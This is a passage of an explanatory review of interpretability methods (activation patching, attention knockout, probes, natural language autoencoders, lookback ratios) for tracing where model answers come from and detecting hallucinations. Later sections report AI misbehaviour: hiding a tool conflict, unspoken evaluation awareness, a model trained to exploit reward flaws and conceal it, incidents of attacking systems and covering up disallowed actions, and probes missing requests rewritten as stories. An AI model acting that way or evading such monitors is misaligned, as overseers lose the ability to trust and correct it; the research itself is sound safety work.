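| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
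| Thought Anchors | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Asking gpt-oss-120b for a ranking | 135.8 | 142.6 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Zeroing attention in one layer | 107.1 | 87.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

On four other datasets, AttriCoT beat Thought Anchors, the closest earlier method, in 15 of 16 comparisons. Part of its lead may come from the test, which, like AttriCoT, uses only the words the model wrote, whereas Thought Anchors measures changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The attention version was an approximation that changed attention weights in one layer and skipped most of the later computation, so its low scores don't show that attention is unimportant.

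AttriCoT keeps the other steps in place, so it measures direct effects and would understate the importance of the ferry sentence. It also can't show what the model would have written without a given step. Finding that out requires removing the step and letting the model continue from there, which takes much more computation. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that linear equations and single removals are limited tools.

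### Blocking attention

Deleting a sentence shows that it matters, but not how its information reaches the answer. To trace this, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They set the attention score between two positions to minus infinity, as a decoder does for later tokens, in every head of several neighbouring layers. This blocks the connection between the positions while leaving the words in the input.

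Their prompts tested memory and contained no document. For example, the model should complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 (the 1.5-billion-parameter version) and GPT-J, and kept only prompts the model completed correctly. When they blocked the last position from attending to the subject, such as "Beats Music", the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. Further experiments suggested that early MLP blocks add facts to the subject's hidden state, and that attention heads in later layers extract the fact needed to complete the prompt.

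An answer from memory can also pass through attention. In the bridge example, "1937" might reach the last position from the words "Golden Gate Bridge" in the question. To test whether the model used the document, researchers have to block attention from the last position to the document's date. If the answer changes, it depended on that connection. If it doesn't, the date may still have reached the last position through a later token, such as a full stop, so a complete test has to block every later token from attending to the date, in all layers.

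Blocking one word also gives the others more weight. In the softmax example from the first section, blocking "1937" would raise the weight of "opened" from 0.24 to 0.73. The answer might therefore change because of the extra weight on other words, or because blocking creates hidden states unlike any the model normally produces. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) controls for this by also blocking other kinds of connections in the same layers.

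The route varies between models. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that blocking the subject or the relation had its main effect in layers 10 to 20, for both English and non-English prompts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that blocking early MLP layers damages recall in GPT and LLaMA models, while blocking early attention layers also does substantial damage in Qwen and a DeepSeek model based on it. Another test in the same paper also disabled attention layers but found only small effects in those two models, so a weak effect in one such test is poor evidence that attention doesn't matter.

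### Switching off heads

Ablating an attention head, or switching it off, tests whether the model depends on it. Bayram's experiment with retrieval heads is a strong example because switching off random heads instead made no difference. But the experiment shows only that finding the passphrase depended on those heads as a group. The same heads might retrieve a date, a name or an irrelevant sentence, so ablation alone doesn't identify which evidence the model used.

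A better experiment for the Golden Gate Bridge example would combine head ablation with a source edit. Researchers could change the document's date to 1939 and, if the model repeats it, switch off the retrieval heads and ask again. An answer of "1937" would suggest that these heads carried the document's date and that the model relied on memory without them.

Researchers must choose a replacement for the head's output. Zero is the simplest choice, but a head may never produce it in normal use. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, zero ablation always takes the network outside its normal range. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the head's average output slightly more principled, but they generally prefer to copy its output from a run on a similar prompt.

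Other heads can also compensate when one is switched off. In one task, the model has to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". When researchers switched off a head that copies the name, a backup head copied it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite another study in which later components made up for about 70 per cent of such losses. At that rate, switching off a head that normally adds 2 to the logit for "1962" might lower the logit by only 0.6, making the head look less important than it is.

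Switching off the likely backups at the same time gives a better estimate. So does freezing the attention of other heads, as Kamath and colleagues did in the Aunt Sally example. Some heads make the right answer less likely, so switching them off improves performance. A test that removes helpful and harmful heads together can make both seem irrelevant.

### Copying states between runs

Activation patching can show where the network carries a piece of information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. In the Golden Gate example, the clean run uses the original document, and the corrupted run uses the version that says 1939. The third run repeats the corrupted run but replaces a chosen hidden state, such as the one for the year in layer 10, with its counterpart from the clean run.

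The usual measure is a logit difference, here the logit for "1937" minus the logit for "1939". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after patching:

recovered = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 3.5 / 5 = 70%

The clean model favours "1937" over "1939" by about 55 to 1, and the corrupted model favours "1939" by about 2.7 to 1. Copying one hidden state from the clean model into the corrupted one makes it favour "1937" again, by about 12 to 1.

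This does not mean that 70 per cent of the answer came from the document. It means that the copied state was enough to restore 70 per cent of the difference that the edit made. The model's memory of the bridge is present in both runs, so the measure subtracts it. The two unpatched runs can give a rough estimate of its strength. Assume that the document pushes equally hard towards whichever year it contains, and that memory pushes equally hard towards 1937 in both runs:

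memory + document = 4

memory − document = −1

The solution is 1.5 for memory and 2.5 for the document. The estimate is wrong if the model gives less weight to a false date than to a true one. The 1.5 would also include any general tendency to write "1937" rather than "1939".

Patching can go in either direction. Denoising copies clean states into a corrupted run to test whether they are enough to restore the answer. Noising copies corrupted states into a clean run to test whether the answer depends on the clean states they replace. Inside the network, denoising is roughly equivalent to testing sufficiency on the input, and noising to testing comprehensiveness. Noising one state can miss evidence that the document repeats, and denoising one state can miss evidence that works only in combination with other evidence.

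Even successful denoising may not show where the model found the evidence. Copying the last token's hidden state after the final layer restores the entire answer, because that state already contains the result of all the earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend testing large parts of the network first, then narrowing to single heads or connections.

### The choice of contrast

Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre reveals the parts of the model that handle the landmark. Translating the prompt into Italian instead reveals the parts that handle the language. For the bridge, changing the year traces the date, while changing the bridge's name traces how the model identifies the bridge. A part of the network that does the same work in both runs won't show up, even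 if the answer depends on it.

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting prompts about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They either replaced the landmark with another or added random noise to its embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, noise made the middle MLP layers seem very important, with a peak two to five times as high as with replacement. In the John and Mary task, the two methods identified different sets of heads. One head that normally helps seemed to do harm under noise, apparently because the noise disrupted its usual attention. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar ones, which keeps both prompts natural. Even then, the patched run mixes states from two texts, so its hidden states may still be unusual.

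The result also depends on the measure. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or 40, depending on its starting value, so Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences. But a patch can improve the logit difference merely by disrupting the model. In the bridge example, a patch that gave the two years equal logits would raise the difference from −1 to 0, which the formula would count as a 20 per cent recovery. Checking each logit separately would reveal the disruption.

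In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call causal methods the "gold standard" for locating responsible components, but the computation required limits how much anyone can test, because each intervention typically needs its own run. Testing every hidden state for a 1,000-token prompt in gpt-oss-120b would take 36,000 runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest using gradients to pick promising candidates and intervening only on those.

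### Interventions on images

With images, researchers can cover part of the picture instead of deleting a sentence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Where It Matters*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether particular objects were present in photographs. They covered either the object or a control region of equal size, and measured how far the logit for "Yes" dropped relative to the logit for "No". When the model had correctly said yes, the drop was 3.32 larger with the object covered than with the control region covered. When the model had missed the object, the drop was only 0.57 larger.

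They then looked at the 453 of 1,500 questions where the model said that an absent object was present. For each one, they used attention weights to choose a real object that might have misled the model. In a strictly controlled set of 136 cases, covering that object corrected 32 of the false answers (23.5 per cent), while covering an equal-sized region that overlapped no labelled object corrected three (2.2 per cent).

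So some hallucinations depend on a real but wrong part of the image. Most of the false answers remained after the intervention, however, and may have come from what the model had learned about typical scenes, from several regions together, or from a region that the attention weights didn't identify. The experiment also uses attention well, as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention.

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, intervened in the part of the network that processes images. They corrupted a picture, restored the hidden state of one image patch at one layer, and measured how much of the original output returned. Across 100 examples with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, the correlation between a patch's influence and its overlap with the object in question was only 0.062. In larger models, the correlation was at most 0.09. The type of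 corruption sometimes changed the result. For LLaVA-NeXT, the correlation was 0.042 with one type and −0.022 with blurring.

The overlap measure probably exaggerates the mismatch. It divides the area shared by the patch and the object's box by the total area the two cover, so a small patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. One of the main examples, a patch with an influence of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, could therefore lie entirely within the object's box. But several other influential patches had no overlap at all, which this measurement problem can't explain.

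Image networks mix information between positions, so the hidden state for a patch of background may contain information about the object. An influential patch outside the object therefore doesn't prove that the model used the wrong part of the picture. Covering part of the picture shows whether the answer depends on what is visible there, whereas restoring a hidden state shows whether that state carries useful information, which may have come from elsewhere in the image.

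## What can be read from hidden states during generation?

The interventions in the previous section need extra runs of the model, sometimes thousands. A probe needs only a short calculation on hidden states the model has already computed, so software can apply one to every token of an answer as the model writes it. The result is a number, such as a 0.9 probability that a date is made up. Some newer tools produce a description in words instead. Both kinds of tool are observational, so they can't show by themselves that the model used the information they detect.

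### How to build a probe

Building a probe starts with labelled outputs. To detect unsupported dates, researchers might collect a few thousand answers and label each date 1 if it is unsupported and 0 if it is supported. They then run the answers through the model and save its hidden states, so that each training example pairs a hidden state with a label.

They also have to choose which layer to read, and there is no standard choice. One of the two main projects below uses a layer 95 per cent of the way through the network, which would be layer 34 of 36 in gpt-oss-120b. The other uses a middle layer.

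The simplest probe is linear:

score = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a learned constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and training had produced weights of 0.8, −0.6 and 1, with b = −1.5. Then w·h is 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.7, adding b gives 1.2, and the score is σ(1.2) = 0.77. For gpt-oss-120b, a linear probe would have 2,880 weights and one constant, a tiny fraction of the model's size.

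Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty for wrong scores. If the label is 1, the penalty is −log(score), which is 0.26 for a score of 0.77 and 3.0 for a score of 0.05.

The probe scores each token, but a user wants one alarm for a date or for a whole answer. Suppose a model writes "born in 2002", the year is wrong, and the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, the maximum of 0.9 would set off the alarm, but the average of 0.33 would not. With the maximum, however, one stray high score is enough for a false alarm, and a long text has many chances to produce one.

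### Made-up names and dates

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They chose these entities instead of whole claims because an entity occupies specific tokens, so a probe can score it as soon as it appears, while a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

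To get labels, the researchers asked models more than 20,000 questions about specialist topics, famous people, scientific references and court cases, and told them to include as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.

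To check these labels, they had a person label 50 entities independently, and the person agreed with Claude on 84 per cent of them. They also inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of the errors (81 per cent) but wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged entities.

During training, the penalty at first applied to every token and gradually shifted to the highest-scoring token in each entity. The probe could then learn to score the wrong digits of "born in 2002" highly without having to do the same for "born". Testing also used the highest token score as the entity's score.

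Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version of the probe with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inserted into the layers before the probe. Unlike a linear probe, the adapters change the model's computation, so they can change what it writes. An added training penalty kept the outputs close to the original model's while preserving most of the gain in detection.

They compared both versions with three measures of uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the model gave its own chosen words a low probability, and entropy is high when it spread probability over many possible next words. Semantic entropy requires sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings differ. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.3-70B:

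| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The training data included no medical or maths prompts from these two tests, so both columns show transfer to new material. The maths result is more surprising because the solutions contain no entities to check, yet the highest token score in a solution predicted whether it was wrong.

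The linear probe leads less consistently on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.92 on trivia, behind plain entropy at 0.94, and was about level with semantic entropy on maths, but it was still clearly ahead on long answers. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, so the expensive labelling of long answers seems necessary.

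The label audit makes the exact scores hard to interpret. If Claude mislabeled entities at random, at the rates found in the Wikipedia test, even a detector that classified every entity correctly would reach an AUROC of at most about 0.82 against those labels. The probes scored higher than that on long answers, so either the labels are more accurate on ordinary answers than in the Wikipedia test, or the probes have partly learned to predict Claude's mistakes.

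A LoRA probe trained on one model also worked on answers written by another, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC, so one set of labels can serve several models. This also means that much of the signal isn't specific to writing the answer, because it is also present in a second model that only reads it.

These probes are the wrong tool for checking an answer against a document, because their labels concern facts about the world. The Tolven Strait Bridge doesn't exist, so a web search finds nothing about it, and the labelling would probably count "1962" as hallucinated even if the model had copied the date correctly from the document. Obeso and colleagues mention earlier probes that CH-Wang and colleagues (2024) trained to detect content inconsistent with a source document, which is closer to what someone asking about a contract needs.

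They also acknowledge that many errors invent no entity but state a false relationship between real ones, such as crediting a real engineer with a bridge that somebody else designed. They don't consider the probes ready for practical use. On long answers, the best probes catch about 70 per cent of hallucinated entities if they also flag 10 per cent of the supported ones. When the researchers used a probe to replace risky answers to short factual questions with "I don't know", achieving a meaningful reduction in errors meant losing about half of the correct answers.

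### How many alarms are right?

A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent may sound tolerable, but its effect depends on how rare the errors are. Take a better probe than any in the long-answer tests, with 90 per cent recall (the share of unsupported entities it catches) and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Apply it to 10,000 entities of which 1 per cent are unsupported:

| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
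|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The probe raises 585 alarms, of which only 90 (15 per cent) are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct at the same recall, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it measures how often a probe scores an unsupported entity above a supported one, which doesn't depend on how rare unsupported entities are. Obeso and colleagues' best probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught 72 per cent of the hallucinated entities in long factual answers at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate. If a fifth of all entities were hallucinated, 64 per cent of its alarms would be right, but if only 1 per cent were, less than 7 per cent of its alarms would be right. The researchers asked for as many details as possible to produce plenty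 of hallucinations, so hallucinations are probably rarer in ordinary use.

Whether 15 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If every alarm stops the model, 495 of the stops will be unnecessary. If each alarm instead sends the entity to a slower, more accurate checker, that checker examines only 585 of the 10,000 entities and can still find 90 of the 100 errors.

### Attacks in very long prompts

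Google DeepMind uses probes in this way, as a first check that takes little compute. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in its products. The paper applies probes to the user's prompt, not to the answer as the model writes it, and leaves probes on outputs to future research. The difficulties the researchers had with long texts would also affect a probe that monitors a long answer.

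Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and the hidden states for many such prompts don't fit in the memory of the chips used for training. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers therefore wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

Earlier designs failed at this because they average over tokens, and a short attack barely changes the average over a long prompt. Suppose a 20-token request scores 5 per token, all other tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. The average is 0.2 in a 100-token prompt, which triggers the alarm, but almost exactly −1 in a 100,000-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on attacks hidden in large amounts of computer code. A probe that averages over tokens missed 99 per cent of them, and an attention probe, which learns to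 give some tokens more weight in the average, missed 88 per cent.

Their MultiMax probe replaces the average with a maximum. A small network first transforms each token's hidden state into a vector y. Several heads, each with its own learned vector v, then score every token, and the probe adds up the highest score from each head:

score = (highest v₁·y over all tokens) + … + (highest vₕ·y over all tokens)

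Harmless text can no longer dilute an attack, and the version trained this way missed only 0.4 per cent of long attacks. But it raised false alarms on 7.8 per cent of long harmless prompts, and a variant with 20 heads did so on 82 per cent. The weakness is again the maximum, since a single token can set off an alarm and longer prompts contain more tokens. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would set off an alarm 0.1 per cent of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens 59 per cent of the time.

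Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise between the two. Their design takes a weighted average within each window of 10 neighbouring tokens and uses the highest result. A single odd token therefore counts for less, but a short attack can still fill a window. The idea of taking the highest average over a moving window comes from McKenzie and colleagues (2025). Their paper *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (NeurIPS) used probes to find conversations that could lead to serious harm. They too used a probe as the first stage before a larger model.

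The table compares these probes with language models asked to classify the prompt. The last column is a weighted error over nine tests. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack because attacks are rare.

| Classifier | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
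| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe (moving window) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

In these results, the language models Flash and Pro have slightly lower errors than every probe, although the paper states in places that its best probes outperform them. The margins of error are wide, so it is fair to call the probes and the language models comparable. The main difference is that the probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run.

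A system that combines the probe with a language model lets a prompt through if the probe's score is very low, treats it as an attack if the score is very high, and sends it to the language model only if the score is in between. Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash for every prompt, although the margins of error overlap here too.

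None of the classifiers performed well against attempts to evade them. When a language model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42 per cent of them and Flash missed 21 per cent.

Reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a high score, is a recent target for probes. *Models know when they’re reward hacking*, by the interpretability company Goodfire (September 2026), describes probes that detect it while it is happening.

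### Hidden states in words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so someone has to suspect a problem before building the probe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that doesn't require choosing what to look for in advance. It turns a hidden state into a few short paragraphs of text and tests the text by trying to reconstruct the hidden state from it.

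The tool consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state in place of a word's embedding and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that the hidden state came from. It reads the description and produces a new vector of the same length. Each training step goes as follows:

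1. Take hidden states from one layer of the original model as it reads ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write descriptions of each one.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description back into a vector.
4. Measure the squared distance between that vector and the original hidden state.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to shrink the distance, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a small one.

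The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained:

1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average hidden state)

A score of 0 means the description does not help reconstruct the hidden state, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Anthropic's versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a sizeable part of each hidden state.

This loop doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while reconstruction continued to improve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, meant to describe what a model might be processing at a given point in a text. This step alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main training, a penalty discouraged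 the verbalizer from straying too far from readable text. To look for a private code in the finished tool, they paraphrased its descriptions, shuffled them or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What the descriptions revealed

Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one case, which closely resembles the Golden Gate Bridge example, testers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the calculation tool returned anything, and that it favored its own result. This was supported by a separate method that traces influence through the network, which found that the model drew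 on both numbers when it wrote the answer, but more strongly on its own.

In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" in the user's message, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

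The tool also produced signs that the model distinguishes tests from real use without mentioning it. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. More than 5 per cent of responses counted in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The share tended to fall when the researchers made the test questions more realistic, which would make sense if the descriptions are picking up something real. But the percentages mean little, because the standard of one description in 50 is arbitrary. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model openly mentioned a test in more responses than the tool flagged, because the sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

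Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some descriptions by intervention. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at the line break mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's hidden state. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. But only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some produced odd lines.

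In a larger test, AI agents had to work out why a modified version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Its trainers had taught it to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it did this. Agents with the autoencoder could find this root cause without access to the training data, but they did not find significantly more of the individual quirks than agents without it. When agents could search the training data, the autoencoder gave no added benefit.

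The verbalizer began as a copy of the model it was describing, so its own weights contained knowledge of the scoring flaws. Its descriptions could have drawn on that knowledge instead of the hidden state it was given. This makes them weaker evidence about a particular hidden state, though an auditor looking for hidden knowledge may not mind where it comes from.

### Invented details

The descriptions regularly contain false statements about the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description included the false claim that the passage referred to a specific work, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. General themes are right more often than names and quotations, and most false claims are at least related to the subject. Training does not seem to reduce the rate of false claims, which stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved.

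Deleting a true claim from a description damages reconstruction of the hidden state more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is invented. Repetition is a better sign, since claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for recurring themes and checking anything important with another method.

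This is a serious limitation for questions about evidence. A description of the model's state as it answers the Golden Gate question might correctly mention a bridge and an opening date but wrongly give the year as 1933, and the year is the detail the user needs to trace.

These checks also cover only claims that a reader can verify against the input text. Nobody can check a claim about what the model is "considering" in the same way. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it might infer something plausible that the hidden state doesn't contain. A linear probe is much less able to do this. The explanations also depend on the choice of layer. In the test with Haiku 3.5, those from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual quirks but never the scoring flaws in general.

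Finally, the method takes a lot of computation. It generates about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so describing one layer at every token of a 1,000-token answer takes half a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. So although the hidden states exist during generation, in practice the tool is better suited to investigating them afterwards.

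### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gets words out of a hidden state with less computation. For each layer, it estimates how a small change to a hidden state would change the final-layer states at the same and later positions, then averages this effect over 1,000 prompts to produce one matrix, the averaged Jacobian. Multiplying a hidden state by that matrix and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of the words that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The basic lens can only list single tokens, so a date that the vocabulary splits into two pieces would not appear whole. Its lists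 are also mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a refined version in *Circuits Updates* that groups similar hidden states, fits a matrix to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. They present it as preliminary work.

### Monitoring beyond written reasoning

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its main effort from seeking complete explanations of neural networks to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey gives one reason for the change. Developers have mostly monitored models by reading their answers and written reasoning, but newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI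 has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal states directly. The team has also put much effort into investigating incidents in which Claude and other AI systems misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up disallowed actions. Those investigations often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context led to the decision.

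## Can attention itself be monitored during generation?

Software can read attention weights during generation, just as it can read hidden states. One simple signal is how much the model attends to the source compared with its own answer so far. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that uses this signal, based on the suspicion that a model attending mainly to its own words is more likely to write something the source doesn't support.

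### The lookback ratio

For each head and each new token, the detector computes

lookback ratio = average weight on source tokens / (average weight on source tokens + average weight on answer tokens so far)

Suppose a document's 100 tokens share 0.6 of a head's weight and the 20 tokens the model has written share the other 0.4. The average weights per token are 0.6 / 100 = 0.006 and 0.4 / 20 = 0.020, so the ratio is 0.006 / 0.026 = 0.23. Most of the weight is on the document, but the ratio is low because the average answer token gets over three times as much weight as the average document token. A head that spread its weight evenly over all 120 tokens would have a ratio of 0.5.

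Llama-2-7B, the main model in the experiments, has 1,024 heads and therefore 1,024 ratios per token. The detector averages each head's ratio over a stretch of the answer and combines the averages with logistic regression:

P(supported) = σ(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄r₁₀₂₄ + b)

This has the same form as a linear probe, with lookback ratios in place of the hidden state.

To get training data, Chuang and colleagues had Llama write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions from documents, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages. People agreed with GPT-4o's verdict on 97 per cent of a sample of 70 summaries. These are the detector's AUROC scores:

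| Trained on | Tested on | Passages marked in advance | Windows of eight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Summaries | Summaries | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Questions | Summaries | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Summaries | Questions | 0.82 | 0.66 |

In the third column, the detector is given the start and end of each suspicious passage. These boundaries aren't known while the model is generating text, so the last column is a better guide to live monitoring. In that column, the detector works well on the task it was trained on but poorly on a new one.

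Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to steer the model. At each step, all the candidate next tokens share the same attention weights, so the detector can't distinguish "1957" from "1962". Instead, the model writes eight alternative continuations of eight tokens each, the software keeps the one the detector scores best, and the process repeats. On a second set of news articles, this raised the share of summaries without unsupported content from 49.0 to 58.6 per cent. However, the model has to write several times as much text as it uses.

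### Separating the document from memory

A low lookback ratio doesn't show whether the model relied on memory instead. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) try to measure reliance on the prompt and reliance on memory separately, for models that answer from retrieved passages, which search software has added to the prompt.

The external context score measures reliance on the retrieved text. For each head, it uses attention weights only to select the 10 per cent of source tokens with the largest weights. It then averages those tokens' final-layer hidden states and calculates how similar the average is to the current token's final hidden state. The score should be high if the head attended to relevant text and the information was still present in the last layer.

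Their parametric knowledge score measures reliance on memory. It converts the hidden state before and after an MLP block into next-token probabilities and measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. The idea is that a large change means the block added something learned in training. ReDeEP then computes

hallucination score = α × (sum of memory scores) − β × (sum of context scores)

over a selected set of MLP blocks and heads, with α and β tuned on labelled data.

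The memory score is the weaker of the two ideas. An MLP block also processes what attention brings in from the document, so it can change the prediction a lot without adding anything from memory. This would be true even for the invented Tolven Strait Bridge.

To support their account, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores with random noise in 32 heads that tend to copy text and, separately, multiplied the output of five late MLP blocks by ten. Each change hurt the model's predictions of supported answers more than the same change to nearby heads or blocks did. So these components matter for writing supported text, but the experiments don't show that the two scores identify the cause of any particular error.

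Sun and colleagues also checked which parts of the source Llama-2-7B attended to when it wrote unsupported passages. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the most heavily attended part bore on the error, and in 77.5 per cent of cases it did. They conclude that the model usually found the right information and then lost it. In those cases, an attention map would have highlighted the relevant evidence even though the model's statement was wrong.

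The token-by-token version of ReDeEP scored 0.73 with Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on source material, in which unsupported passages of the answers are marked. The context score alone reached 0.72 and the memory score alone 0.70, so combining them helped only slightly.

Even the 0.73 is misleading, because RAGTruth mixes three tasks and hallucinations are much more common in one of them, as Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. When Llama-2-7B described a business from a structured record, 86 per cent of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 52 per cent for questions and 46 per cent for summaries. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else scores 0.71. Within the three tasks, ReDeEP scored 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58, the first of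 which is worse than guessing. With settings tuned on RAGTruth, it scored 0.50 on another dataset. Dubanowska and colleagues found that detectors based on hidden states transferred about as badly.

*FACTUM* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the context score counts instructions and the user's question as source material. This conflicts with the formula Sun and colleagues give, which covers only the retrieved text. Measuring each segment separately avoids the problem. For example, *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) computes lookback ratios for four segments, including the system instructions, the question and the answer so far.

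### The same position, a different head

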